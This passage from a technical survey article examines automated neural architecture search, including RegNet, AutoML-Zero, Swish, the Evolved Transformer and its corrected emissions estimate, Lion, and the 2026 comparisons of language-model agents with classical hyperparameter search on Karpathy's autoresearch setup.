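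Xie and colleagues drew five networks from each type of graph and reported the average result rather than the best. The table shows ImageNet results for networks small enough to run on phones.

| Network | Source of the design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-C | Evolutionary search | 75.7% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | Human | 74.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | Human | 74.7% |
| Random wiring, Watts–Strogatz | Average of five random draws | 74.7% |
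| NASNet-A | Reinforcement-learning search | 74.0% |
| DARTS | Gradient-based search | 73.1% |

Larger versions averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50 and 78.4% for ResNeXt-50 with about the same computation. The random networks had more weights, and their training recipe included extra regularization that switched off connections during training. These differences may explain some of the 1.9-point lead over ResNet-50.

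Accuracy depended much more on which random process a person picked than on which network that process generated. The five networks from any one type of graph typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The differences between types were much larger. One Barabási–Albert setting averaged 70.7%, three points below the best Watts–Strogatz setting. Replacing the convolution in every node with another operation left the types in nearly the same order.

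Xie and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their networks still depend on human design. They chose the graph models, the operation in each node and the stages, and tuned each model's one or two settings by trial and error. In their view, design had moved from the network to the process that generates networks, and this also explained why random search succeeded in the NASNet space.

### RegNet: improving the space instead of searching it

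Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method in *Designing Network Design Spaces*. They started with a broad space of ResNeXt-like networks with four stages. Each stage had four settings: the number of blocks, their width, how much each block narrows the data in the middle (the bottleneck ratio) and the number of filters in each group. They trained 500 random networks for 10 epochs each on ImageNet and plotted the share of networks below each level of error. They then looked for patterns in the good networks, restricted the space to match them and sampled again to see whether the whole distribution had improved.

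| Restriction, added to those above | Free settings | Possible networks | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 13 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | Almost none |
| Same group width in every stage | 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | Almost none |
| Width never decreases | 10 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | Much better |
| Number of blocks never decreases | 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | Better |
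| Widths follow a rounded straight line (RegNet) | 6 | 3 × 10⁸ | Better on average, best networks as good |

The last restriction came from plotting the 20 best networks together. Their widths varied individually but clustered around a straight line, so the researchers described the width of block *j* as

$$u_j = w_0 + w_a\, j$$

and then rounded each width to the nearest power of a multiplier *w*<sub>m</sub>, times *w*<sub>0</sub>. With *w*<sub>0</sub> = *w*<sub>a</sub> = 48, *w*<sub>m</sub> = 2 and eight blocks, for example, the line gives 48, 96, 144 and so on up to 384. Rounding on a logarithmic scale turns this into 48, 96, 192, 192, 192, 384, 384, 384, which is a network with four stages. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* now teaches the result as a few simple design rules.

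In the RegNet space, a random search of about 32 networks is likely to find a good one. The researchers picked each final network from only 25 random draws at its level of computation, taking the best. RegNet's advantage over the original space also held for larger networks, longer training, five stages and other kinds of block, none of which they had used to design it.

"Designing Network Design Spaces" compared RegNets with EfficientNets, a leading family built by automated search and then scaled up using a human-designed rule. It trained both families with the same plain 100-epoch recipe, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each.

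| Computation per image (billions of multiply-adds) | EfficientNet error | RegNet error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| 4.2 and 4.0 | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| 9.9 and 8.0 | 21.5% | 20.1% |

With the plain training recipe, EfficientNet was better for small networks and RegNet was better for large ones. The large RegNets also ran up to five times as fast as EfficientNets on a GPU. But the largest EfficientNet in the table had a published error of 16.7% with its own, much stronger recipe, 4.8 points lower than with the plain one. The paper reports no results for RegNets trained with the stronger recipe, so it doesn't show which family would be better if each were trained as well as possible.

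RegNet is a good result for human judgement informed by experiments. The researchers estimated that training 100 of their small networks took about as much computation as training one ResNet-50 in full. If each of the six spaces in the table took 500 networks, the evidence for the design rules required about as much computation as 30 ResNet-50 runs. The trials were random, so a program could have chosen them, but people decided what to plot, noticed the line and proposed each restriction.

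### AutoML-Zero: removing most of the human structure

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) went in the opposite direction in *AutoML-Zero*, searching a space with no layers, gradients or training procedure. They used regularized evolution, the same strategy Esteban Real had led work on in the NASNet space. Each candidate is a short program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. The functions can use 65 operations from school mathematics below calculus, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and taking a sine. Evolution starts with empty programs and inserts, removes or alters instructions at random.

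Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even after the team allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each function, only about one random program in 10⁷ matched a hand-designed method at linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. On harder variants, as few as one in 10¹² did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. On data with a nonlinear relationship, random search found nothing, while evolution produced a two-layer neural network along with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust its weights.

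For the main experiment, the team lifted the restrictions and searched for programs that tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. On pairs of classes the search had not used, programs from 13 of the 20 searches beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The team tuned the best program for full-sized images, gave the hand-designed competitors the same total compute, and measured accuracy on the test set.

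| Method | Accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Logistic regression | 77.65% |

The evolved program also won on three other image data sets. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined the weights from all its training steps. Removing the last technique lowered its score by 4.11 points, more than removing any of the other three. Researchers already knew all four techniques, but nobody had put them in the search space.

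Evolution also adapted to the task, and did so too consistently for luck to explain. When training was limited to a few passes through the data, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that falls during training, compared with 3 of 30 when training ran longer.

Each search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, so the 20 searches took a million core-days, or about 2,700 years on one core. At 2,000 programs per second on each core, the slower end of the reported speed, a single search could go through nearly 9 trillion programs, compared with the 20,000 networks tried in NASNet's search. This volume depended on human engineering. In a smaller version of the experiment, without the team's four improvements to evolution, none of 30 searches beat a plain neural network, while about half did with them. Two of the four save compute by recognizing programs that behave identically and by stopping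 weak ones early.

Real and colleagues also acknowledge that some human design remained. Programs process one example at a time, so the search cannot discover techniques that compare several examples. The search space has no loops, so evolution has to invent each layer separately, and the space cannot express a convolution. People also had to work through the evolved code to find settings that happened to suit the small tasks but would have failed on full-sized images.

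### Did human insight do the work, or did the program have no room?

These results could mean either that people had solved most of the problem before any search began, or that the architectures in cell spaces are so uniformly good that searching them cannot show whether a program chooses well.

The first reading is right about where the accuracy came from. Changing the training recipe affected results several times as much as changing the search strategy, and RegNet did about as well as EfficientNet with 25 random draws from a carefully designed space. AutoML-Zero supports this reading with the opposite case, a search space with almost nothing built in. A million core-days of search beat a two-layer network by less than two points and failed to find the convolution, which designers of cell spaces build in.

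The programs could still choose well, since their advantage over random search grew when the search space was harder. The clearest evidence comes from AutoML-Zero's regression experiments, where the same evolutionary strategy widened its lead over random search as good candidates became rarer. Bender and colleagues' results with TuNAS fit this pattern too, though less clearly.

A larger search space means more failed trials, however. AutoML-Zero could run trillions of them because each took less than a millisecond. When a trial takes a GPU-day, the space has to be narrowed first, and people did most of that narrowing in all the network searches described here.

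## Which discoveries lasted, and whether they held at larger scale

Benchmark results mix the effect of a search with the effects of the search space, the training recipe and the budget. Later use gives a different kind of evidence. If a search found something useful, engineers should still be using it in new networks years later, and independent researchers should be able to measure the benefit. Few discoveries have done well by both measures, and the ones that spread furthest in language models are small.

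### Swish

A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes each result through an activation function. Without that function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, max(*x*, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a better function.

"Searching for Activation Functions" built candidate activation functions from units, each of which applies one of 25 simple functions to each of two inputs and combines the results with one of 10 two-input functions. A single unit has 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 versions, few enough to test them all. Chains of several units gave around 10¹² candidates, so the paper searched those with a reinforcement-learning controller like Zoph and Le's. It scored each candidate by training a small network, ResNet-20, with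 that function for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

The best function, which they named Swish, was

$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *β* is either fixed or learned. For large inputs, positive or negative, Swish is close to ReLU, but it dips smoothly below zero in between. With *β* = 1, an input of −1 gives −0.27.

Trying every combination would have found Swish without a clever search strategy. The designers' list of two-input functions already included σ(*x*₁) · *x*₂, so Swish fits in one unit. It also wasn't entirely new. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls it the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits Elfwing and colleagues with the *β* = 1 version, which they had designed by hand for reinforcement learning.

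Ramachandran and colleagues then tested eight of the top activation functions in three larger networks, and two did badly. On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer ResNet reached 74.2% accuracy with ReLU and 75.1% with Swish, but only 52.8% with the worst of the eight. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a small NASNet and 0.6 in a larger network.

The most useful independent test used Transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A Transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained dozens of variants with about 223 million parameters on the same web text, using nearly the same settings. Some variants had gated feed-forward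 layers, which transform the input in two ways, apply an activation function to one result and multiply it by the other. The table gives the loss at the end of training (lower is better).

| Activation function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 1.803 |
| GELU (hand-designed) | 1.838 | 1.792 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 1.789 |
| Sigmoid | 1.867 | 1.814 |
| None | Not tested | 1.798 |

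Swish was slightly worse than ReLU in an ordinary layer. Its gated version, SwiGLU, had the lowest loss in the table, but gating was a human idea, and a gate with no activation function achieved about four-fifths of SwiGLU's improvement over the plain ReLU network. The gap of 0.003 between SwiGLU and its GELU counterpart is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of one network.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* that SwiGLU became a standard part of language models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. They also found that replacing Swish with GELU in the gated layers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model made no measurable difference. Swish has lasted as part of SwiGLU, but the hand-designed GELU would apparently have worked as well.

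### EfficientNet and MobileNetV3

Search had a larger role in image networks such as EfficientNet, where people used it to design a starting network and then scaled that network up. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that programmers had by then made more than 4,000 copies of public code for EfficientNet and its relative EfficientDet. This shows wide interest in the networks, but not that they were better than the alternatives.

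With the same plain training recipe, EfficientNet outperformed RegNet only at small sizes. The human-designed scaling rule may have contributed as much to the lack of an advantage at larger sizes as the network that the search found.

MobileNetV3, a network for phones, combined automated search with changes made by hand. Bender and colleagues later ran the TuNAS search in a space modelled on it. The network they found beat the existing reference network by only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that MobileNetV3's design was already very good for its purpose.

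### The Evolved Transformer

David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang of Google published the Evolved Transformer in 2019. They used an evolutionary search on English-to-German translation and put the original, human-designed Transformer in the starting population, so the search began from a strong design.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, noted that the best Evolved Transformer scored 29.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, only 0.1 more than the previous record. The efficiency claim was more impressive. Patterson and colleagues report that a medium-sized Evolved Transformer matched a large ordinary Transformer with 37% fewer parameters and 25% less energy for training.

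Narang and colleagues got mixed results with the Evolved Transformer. It scored 26.58 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 26.62 for the ordinary Transformer. It needed 11% fewer operations but completed 12% fewer training steps per second, so it did not save time. It did better than the ordinary Transformer on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but much worse at summarizing articles.

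Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained both designs at five sizes.

| Size | Parameters, ordinary | Parameters, evolved | SuperGLUE, ordinary | SuperGLUE, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
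| XL | 2.9 billion | 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The candidates in the original search had about 64 million parameters, according to Patterson and colleagues, so the Evolved Transformer led near the size at which the search had tested it and trailed at every larger size. The evidence for the lead at small sizes is weak, because the evolved networks had 19% and 32% more parameters at the two smallest sizes and trailed at all five sizes on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. The deficits of more than three points at the base and XL sizes are clearer.

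### Why a small-scale lead can disappear

Architectures can differ in how much they gain from extra compute. Suppose one design has a loss of 3.00 at the scale of the search and improves by 0.30 each time compute grows tenfold, while another has a loss of 2.95 and improves by 0.27. A search would choose the second. But its lead of 0.05 shrinks by 0.03 with every tenfold increase, so it is gone once compute has grown by a factor of

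$$10^{0.05/0.03} \approx 46$$

At 1,000 times the compute, the rejected design is ahead, at 2.10 against 2.14. These numbers are invented, but Tay and colleagues measured differences of this kind. They fitted a line relating compute to performance for each of 11 architectures. For performance on the pretraining text, the slope was 0.54 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer. For later tasks, the slopes were 0.28 and 0.22. The ordinary Transformer had the steepest slope of the 11 in both cases, although it was not always the best at a given size.

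A change that improves a small model can also fail completely in a larger one. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications, most of them hand-designed, with the same data and training recipe. One of them, HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal values, significantly improved a 24-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. In a 28-layer model with 3 billion parameters, all three training attempts broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, probably because this arrangement amplifies variation from layer to layer, so it can work in a shallower network but fail in a deeper one.

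The third problem is luck. Six of the 19 modifications beat the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters by more than two standard deviations. But if none of the 19 had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would still be

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

After a correction for the number of tests, only two modifications, HybridNorm and Softpick, remained significant. An architecture search that tries thousands of candidates has the same multiple-testing problem on a larger scale.

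Seven modifications that looked promising at the smaller size completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model there. However, their ranking at the smaller size did not predict their ranking at the larger one (Spearman correlation of −0.27). Neither finding is firm, because a correlation like that can easily arise by chance with seven items, and a single unlucky run of the 3-billion-parameter standard model would have made every modification look better. If the pattern is real, small experiments can help people discard bad ideas but not identify the best of the good ones, which a search must do to choose its winner.

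The metric used to rank candidates also matters. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 language tasks by 16 percentage points. Ranking by loss alone would have made the sigmoid version look almost as good as the original.

### Few human changes transferred either

Modifications invented by people often fail too, so these failures should not count against automated search alone. Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 modifications, nearly all invented by people, and most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the ones that helped were simple (such as a new activation function), added parameters or slowed the network down, or were first developed in the codebase the team used for its tests.

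Bad implementation or insufficient tuning could explain the disappointing results. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the designs that had done poorly. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for that design, but they did not run the same test on the Evolved Transformer.

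NASNet showed that a design found on CIFAR-10 can transfer to ImageNet. But the ordinary Transformer was already hard for both people and programs to improve on.

### Primer and Lion

*Primer* (2021), also led by David So, searched for more efficient Transformers for language modelling. Two changes produced most of its gains. The more effective one squared the output of ReLU. The other added small convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring words, inside the attention layers.

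Squared ReLU is closely related to the gated layers that humans had designed. A gated layer with ReLU multiplies max(*Ux*, 0) by *Vx*, where *U* and *V* are separate sets of weights. If *U* and *V* are equal, the result is

$$\max(Ux, 0) \cdot Ux = \max(Ux, 0)^2$$

which is squared ReLU. *Primer* reports that the squared version works better than gated layers, including SwiGLU. Zhao and colleagues compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at equal parameter counts. It raised average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 0.9 at 3 billion. The first gain was not significant after correction, and the second comes from one run of each model. Squared ReLU is therefore a promising result that has not yet had a decisive test.

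Lion is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it by searching over short programs (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023), much as AutoML-Zero had done, and several researchers worked on both. Its simple formula uses the sign of an average of gradients, so it keeps the direction of each change and ignores its size.

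Chen and colleagues report that Lion raised the accuracy of an image Transformer on ImageNet by up to 2% and cut the compute needed to pretrain on a larger image collection by up to a factor of five. It also cut the training compute for image-generating diffusion models by up to a factor of 2.3. Its advantage over Adam, a standard optimizer, was less certain in language modelling, where they describe its performance as "similar or better". The gains grew with the number of examples processed at each step, and in some settings they were small or not statistically significant.

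All of those are the team's own results, but Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, which is better evidence of practical value than another benchmark. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that a rule found on small tasks may not suit full-scale language models, where gradients and hardware limits can be quite different. Because Lion is a short formula rather than a network, people can at least analyse and test it directly.

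### Searching inside a trained language model

Training a large language model from scratch takes so much compute that nobody can train thousands of full-sized candidates. Many recent searches therefore start with a model that already works and change part of it.

Gu, Hu and colleagues built Jet-Nemotron (2025) with a method they call "post neural architecture search" because it begins after pretraining. The method searches for more efficient attention layers and keeps the trained model's feed-forward weights.

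*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), from NVIDIA, shows how narrow such a search can be. It describes compressing a parent model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. The parent is a mixture of experts, meaning that each word passes through only a few of its many small subnetworks. Compression reduced the number of parameters active at a time from about 12 billion to about 9 billion.

A small component called a router learns which parts of the parent to keep. Engineers set a target size based on the precision of the stored numbers and the expected workload. The compressed model, or student, learns by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the parent's outputs. The quantity to minimize is

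$$L_{distill}(\theta, \psi) + \lambda\, L_{budget}(\psi)$$

where *θ* stands for the student's weights, *ψ* for the router's, and *λ* for how strongly the search penalizes missing the target size. Both terms train the router, but only distillation trains the student's weights. The number of experts that process each word stays fixed throughout. The program thus chooses what to remove, and the student inherits its basic design and its starting weights from the parent.

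Other recent work covers small models and hybrids, which combine ordinary attention with operations that need less computation on long texts. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a hybrid found by search beat every baseline of about 500 million parameters by at least 1.21% in accuracy on reasoning tasks. *LLMForge* (2026) searches for language models that suit particular hardware outside data centres. *DASH* (2026) applies differentiable search, the approach behind DARTS, to hybrid attention, and according to its title the search takes minutes on a single GPU. That time covers only the search, so it can't be compared with the thousands of GPU-days that NASNet took to train every candidate from random weights.

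### The emissions estimate and its correction

The Evolved Transformer became better known for the supposed carbon emissions of its search than for its translation results. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide, about five times their figure for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

They knew that the search had used 979 million training steps in total. They also knew that a large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. The calculation was

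(979,000,000 ÷ 300,000) × 84 hours ≈ 274,120 hours on eight GPUs

They multiplied this by the measured power use of the GPUs and their host computer, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the result to emissions using the average for American electricity.

The mistake was using 84 hours, which is the training time for a network with 213 million parameters. The researchers had searched with much smaller networks as a proxy and enlarged the best designs afterwards. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, recalculated the figures.

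| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Eight P100 GPUs | 200 TPU v2 chips |
| Running time | 274,120 hours | 6.8 days |
| Energy | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Emissions | 284 tons | 3.2 tons |

The original estimate was too high by a factor of 88. Patterson and colleagues attribute a factor of 18.7 to the misunderstanding about proxies. The remaining factor of about 4.7 comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

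Three of the people behind the correction, So, Liang and Le, had created the Evolved Transformer, so they had an interest in a low estimate. But Strubell and colleagues' paper supports them. It also estimated the search time on Google's TPUs at 32,623 hours, close to the 32,640 hours that 200 chips would run in 6.8 days. (The paper labels its figure as hours on a TPU core rather than a chip.) Strubell and colleagues based their emissions estimate on GPUs because they had no public data on how much power TPUs used.

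Such errors are common when outsiders have to reconstruct a calculation. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) puts the errors in outside estimates of unreported emissions at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, and recommends that researchers publish the figures themselves.

### When a search repays its cost

News reports also treated the estimate as if it applied to training one model. Researchers run a search once for a given kind of problem and search space, and anyone can then use the resulting design. If the search takes energy *S* and the new design saves energy *s* in each training run, the total savings equal the energy used by the search after *S*/*s* runs.

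Training a translation network took about 40 kWh with the ordinary Transformer and 30 kWh with the evolved one on the same TPUs. The search used 7,500 kWh, so it takes 750 training runs to save that much energy at 10 kWh each. A single training run of a larger network can save as much as the search used. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this choice avoided 48.5 tons of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced.

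The 15-to-1 figure depends on how much an ordinary Transformer would have emitted in Meena's place. Meena's training emitted 96.4 tons, which the calculation implies is about a third less than the ordinary Transformer would have emitted. If the saving were 25%, as measured on translation, it would be 32 tons, and the ratio would be 10 to 1. The saving could also be much smaller. Tay and colleagues found that, at roughly Meena's size, the evolved design predicted text less well, needed more computation and ran more slowly than the ordinary one. This makes a large saving harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, because their networks and task differed from Meena's.

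Saving energy when running a model can matter more than saving it in training. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation goes into running finished models. If training takes 10 units of energy and use takes 90, a design that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy in use by a fifth lowers the total from 100 to 92. This favours searching for networks that run efficiently on phones or in heavily used services, even when the search itself takes a lot of energy.

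Choosing experiments by hand also takes compute, which researchers rarely report but a fair comparison would include. Strubell and colleagues examined the records of one of their own projects, a language-analysis program that took six months to develop. They had run 4,789 training jobs, which used 9,998 GPU-days and emitted an estimated 36 tons of CO2 equivalent. That is about 11 times the corrected figure of 3.2 tons for the Evolved Transformer search, though the two estimates use different hardware and electricity assumptions, and the 3.2 tons cover only the search itself and not the work that led up to it.

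## Language-model agents as the chooser of experiments

Most of the search programs in the earlier sections began with no knowledge of neural networks. Zoph and Le's controller gave every filter size almost the same probability at first, and AutoML-Zero started from empty programs. These search programs could also try only the candidates their designers allowed. A language-model agent is a language model that proposes experiments, edits code, runs it and reads the results. Its training text included much of the published research on machine learning, so it can begin with settings that usually work, and it can write changes that its designers did not specify in advance.

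This prior knowledge makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent may do well by learning from its trials or by remembering a good configuration. Comparing it with random search at the same budget doesn't show which happened. To tell which, researchers have to give random search the same starting point, withhold trial results from the agent, or hide what the problem is about. Several teams ran tests of this kind in 2026.

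### The autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small code repository in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on one GPU. It has three important files. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second, train.py, contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines, according to Data Science Dojo, and the agent may change any of it. The third, program.md, contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain English.

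VibeCodeHQ sets out the procedure in program.md. The agent creates a new branch of the code, reads the files, checks that the data exists, starts a log and runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. It then repeats this cycle until somebody stops it:

1. Make one change to train.py and save it as a new version.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Read the validation score and peak memory use from the output.
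4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so scores stay comparable when the agent changes the design.

The rule in the last step is ordinary local search, which did well on tables of pre-trained architectures. Here a language model picks each change, whereas that method tries neighbours in a random or fixed order. The loop is also vulnerable to noisy scores, as local search is, because once a design gets a lucky score, every later change has to beat it. As in other searches with short training runs, the five-minute limit favours designs that learn quickly.

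### Nine methods on one training script

In March 2026, Fabio Ferreira, Frank Hutter and colleagues used autoresearch to compare language models with classical search. Hutter had helped develop SMAC and BOHB, so the team had experience with classical methods and perhaps some attachment to them. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites their result as evidence that an agent's edits to a script like the one in autoresearch behave like hyperparameter search.

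The researchers listed 14 hyperparameters of the script, including the network's depth, several learning rates, the batch sizes and the pattern of attention layers. Every trial lasted five minutes. Each search had 24 hours of training on one H200 GPU, and the main comparison repeated each search with three random seeds. The nine methods were:

- four classical ones: random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method;
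- two versions of LLAMBO, which asks a language model to predict scores and propose candidates, much as Bayesian optimization does with a statistical model;
- an agent that could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters;
- an agent that could rewrite train.py;
- Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

| Method | Language model | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
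| TPE | None | 0.9768 |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 |
| Agent confined to 14 hyperparameters | Qwen3.5 | 0.9904 |

The confined agent did worse than random search. One reason may be that it hardly explored. With the smallest language model (0.8 billion parameters), the standard deviation of the agent's choices for each setting averaged only 0.037 of the allowed range, whereas uniform random draws would give about 0.29. The researchers also observed that language models had trouble keeping track of earlier trials.

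Agents that could edit the code did much better than random search, and the one with Opus 4.6 almost matched TPE. However, the code-editing agent and TPE differed in both search method and search space. TPE was given a short list of settings and ranges chosen by people, while the agent had to work out what was worth changing. The near tie is therefore a better result for the agent than it looks, but it doesn't show which is better at choosing experiments in the same space.

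### The hybrid

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Instead of a population of candidates, it keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and draws each new candidate *x* from it:

$$x = m + \sigma y, \qquad y \sim N(0, C)$$

CMA-ES draws candidates from a distribution centred on the vector *m*. The step size *σ* controls how widely the draws spread, and the covariance matrix *C* gives the distribution its shape. After each batch of trials, the program moves *m* towards the best candidates and stretches *C* in the directions where they lay. It increases *σ* if successive moves point the same way and reduces it if they cancel out. If deeper networks need lower learning rates, the distribution becomes a tilted ellipse, and draws with greater depth usually have lower learning rates. CMA-ES can learn this relationship from scores alone, but it uses no information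 about what depth or a learning rate is.

Centaur lets a language model decide 30% of the trials. The model receives CMA-ES's mean *m*, step size *σ* and a summary of its covariance matrix *C*, along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and can override CMA-ES's proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and a long attention window in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, shortened the window in every layer, which takes less memory, and raised one of the learning rates from 0.208 to 0.3. The resulting configuration had the best score of that search so far.

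In the same search, the language model chose 88 of 275 trials (32%) and produced 6 of the 24 improvements (25%), so its trials were slightly less likely to set a new record than those from CMA-ES. They could still have helped by moving the search to a region CMA-ES would have missed, but these counts don't show whether they did.

### Out-of-memory failures

If a network or batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the run crashes and produces no score. The researchers concluded that avoiding these crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of candidates. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the two versions of LLAMBO lost 59% and 64% of their trials to out-of-memory crashes.

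Crashes are quick, though, so they take up a smaller share of the budget than of the trials. A 24-hour budget has room for 288 five-minute runs. The version of LLAMBO with the 64% failure rate started 668 trials and finished about 240, so by this count it lost only about a sixth of the useful trials it could have run.

Avoiding crashes was also not enough to produce a good score. The confined agent with the same small model crashed in only 16% of trials, about the same as Centaur's 15% with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet its average score was 0.9908. It avoided the regions where trials crash by staying close to one configuration, so it also missed the regions with good scores.

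An agent that edits code can also fail by introducing programming errors. When the code-editing agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, 87% to 94% of its trials failed, mostly because of such errors.

### How firm the ranking is

TPE beat the best code-editing agent, which used Opus 4.6, by 0.0002 bits per byte. With three runs per method, that difference is a tie, since the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0036 for CMA-ES and 0.0046 for the code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers' statement that code editing narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it is too strong for Opus 4.6.

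Their claim that a hybrid with a 0.8-billion-parameter model outperforms every classical method has the same weakness. The hybrid scored 0.9766, also 0.0002 from TPE's score. Centaur with Opus 4.6 has a larger lead of 0.0046 over CMA-ES. But given the reported standard deviations of 0.0012 and 0.0036, a t-test that allows for unequal spreads gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so the lead could reasonably be due to luck.

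It is also unclear how much the hybrid gained from the stronger language model. When the researchers reduced the small model's share of trials from 30% to 10%, its score improved to 0.9744, almost as good as Opus 4.6 with 30%. That figure is the best of five shares and comes from only two runs, so it probably overstates how well the small model does. The hybrid did worse when the language model had most of the trials. With an 80% share, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

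The budget covered only the time spent training candidates. Running a language model also takes compute, and counting it would have given the classical methods more trials. The comparison also had no early-stopping method such as Hyperband or ASHA. Some five-minute runs must look hopeless after one minute, and early stopping had already made random search much more competitive with DARTS. Both omissions favour the agents. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which could shift the comparison in the agents' favour.

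### How much comes from the starting point

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim that language models find good settings in very few trials. It used an advisor built on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to tune standard models on eight tabular data sets, with five random splits of each. The table gives the average validation accuracy of the best candidate found so far.

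| Method | 1 trial | 5 trials | 12 trials | 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model advisor | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | Not run on all data sets |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

The advisor led random search by five points after one trial because its first trial was a fixed default configuration that people had chosen. The program scored that configuration before calling the language model. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same first trial, the advisor led by 0.20 points after two trials, was level after five and trailed by 0.37 after twelve. On test data, the advisor's final choice was no better than the default.

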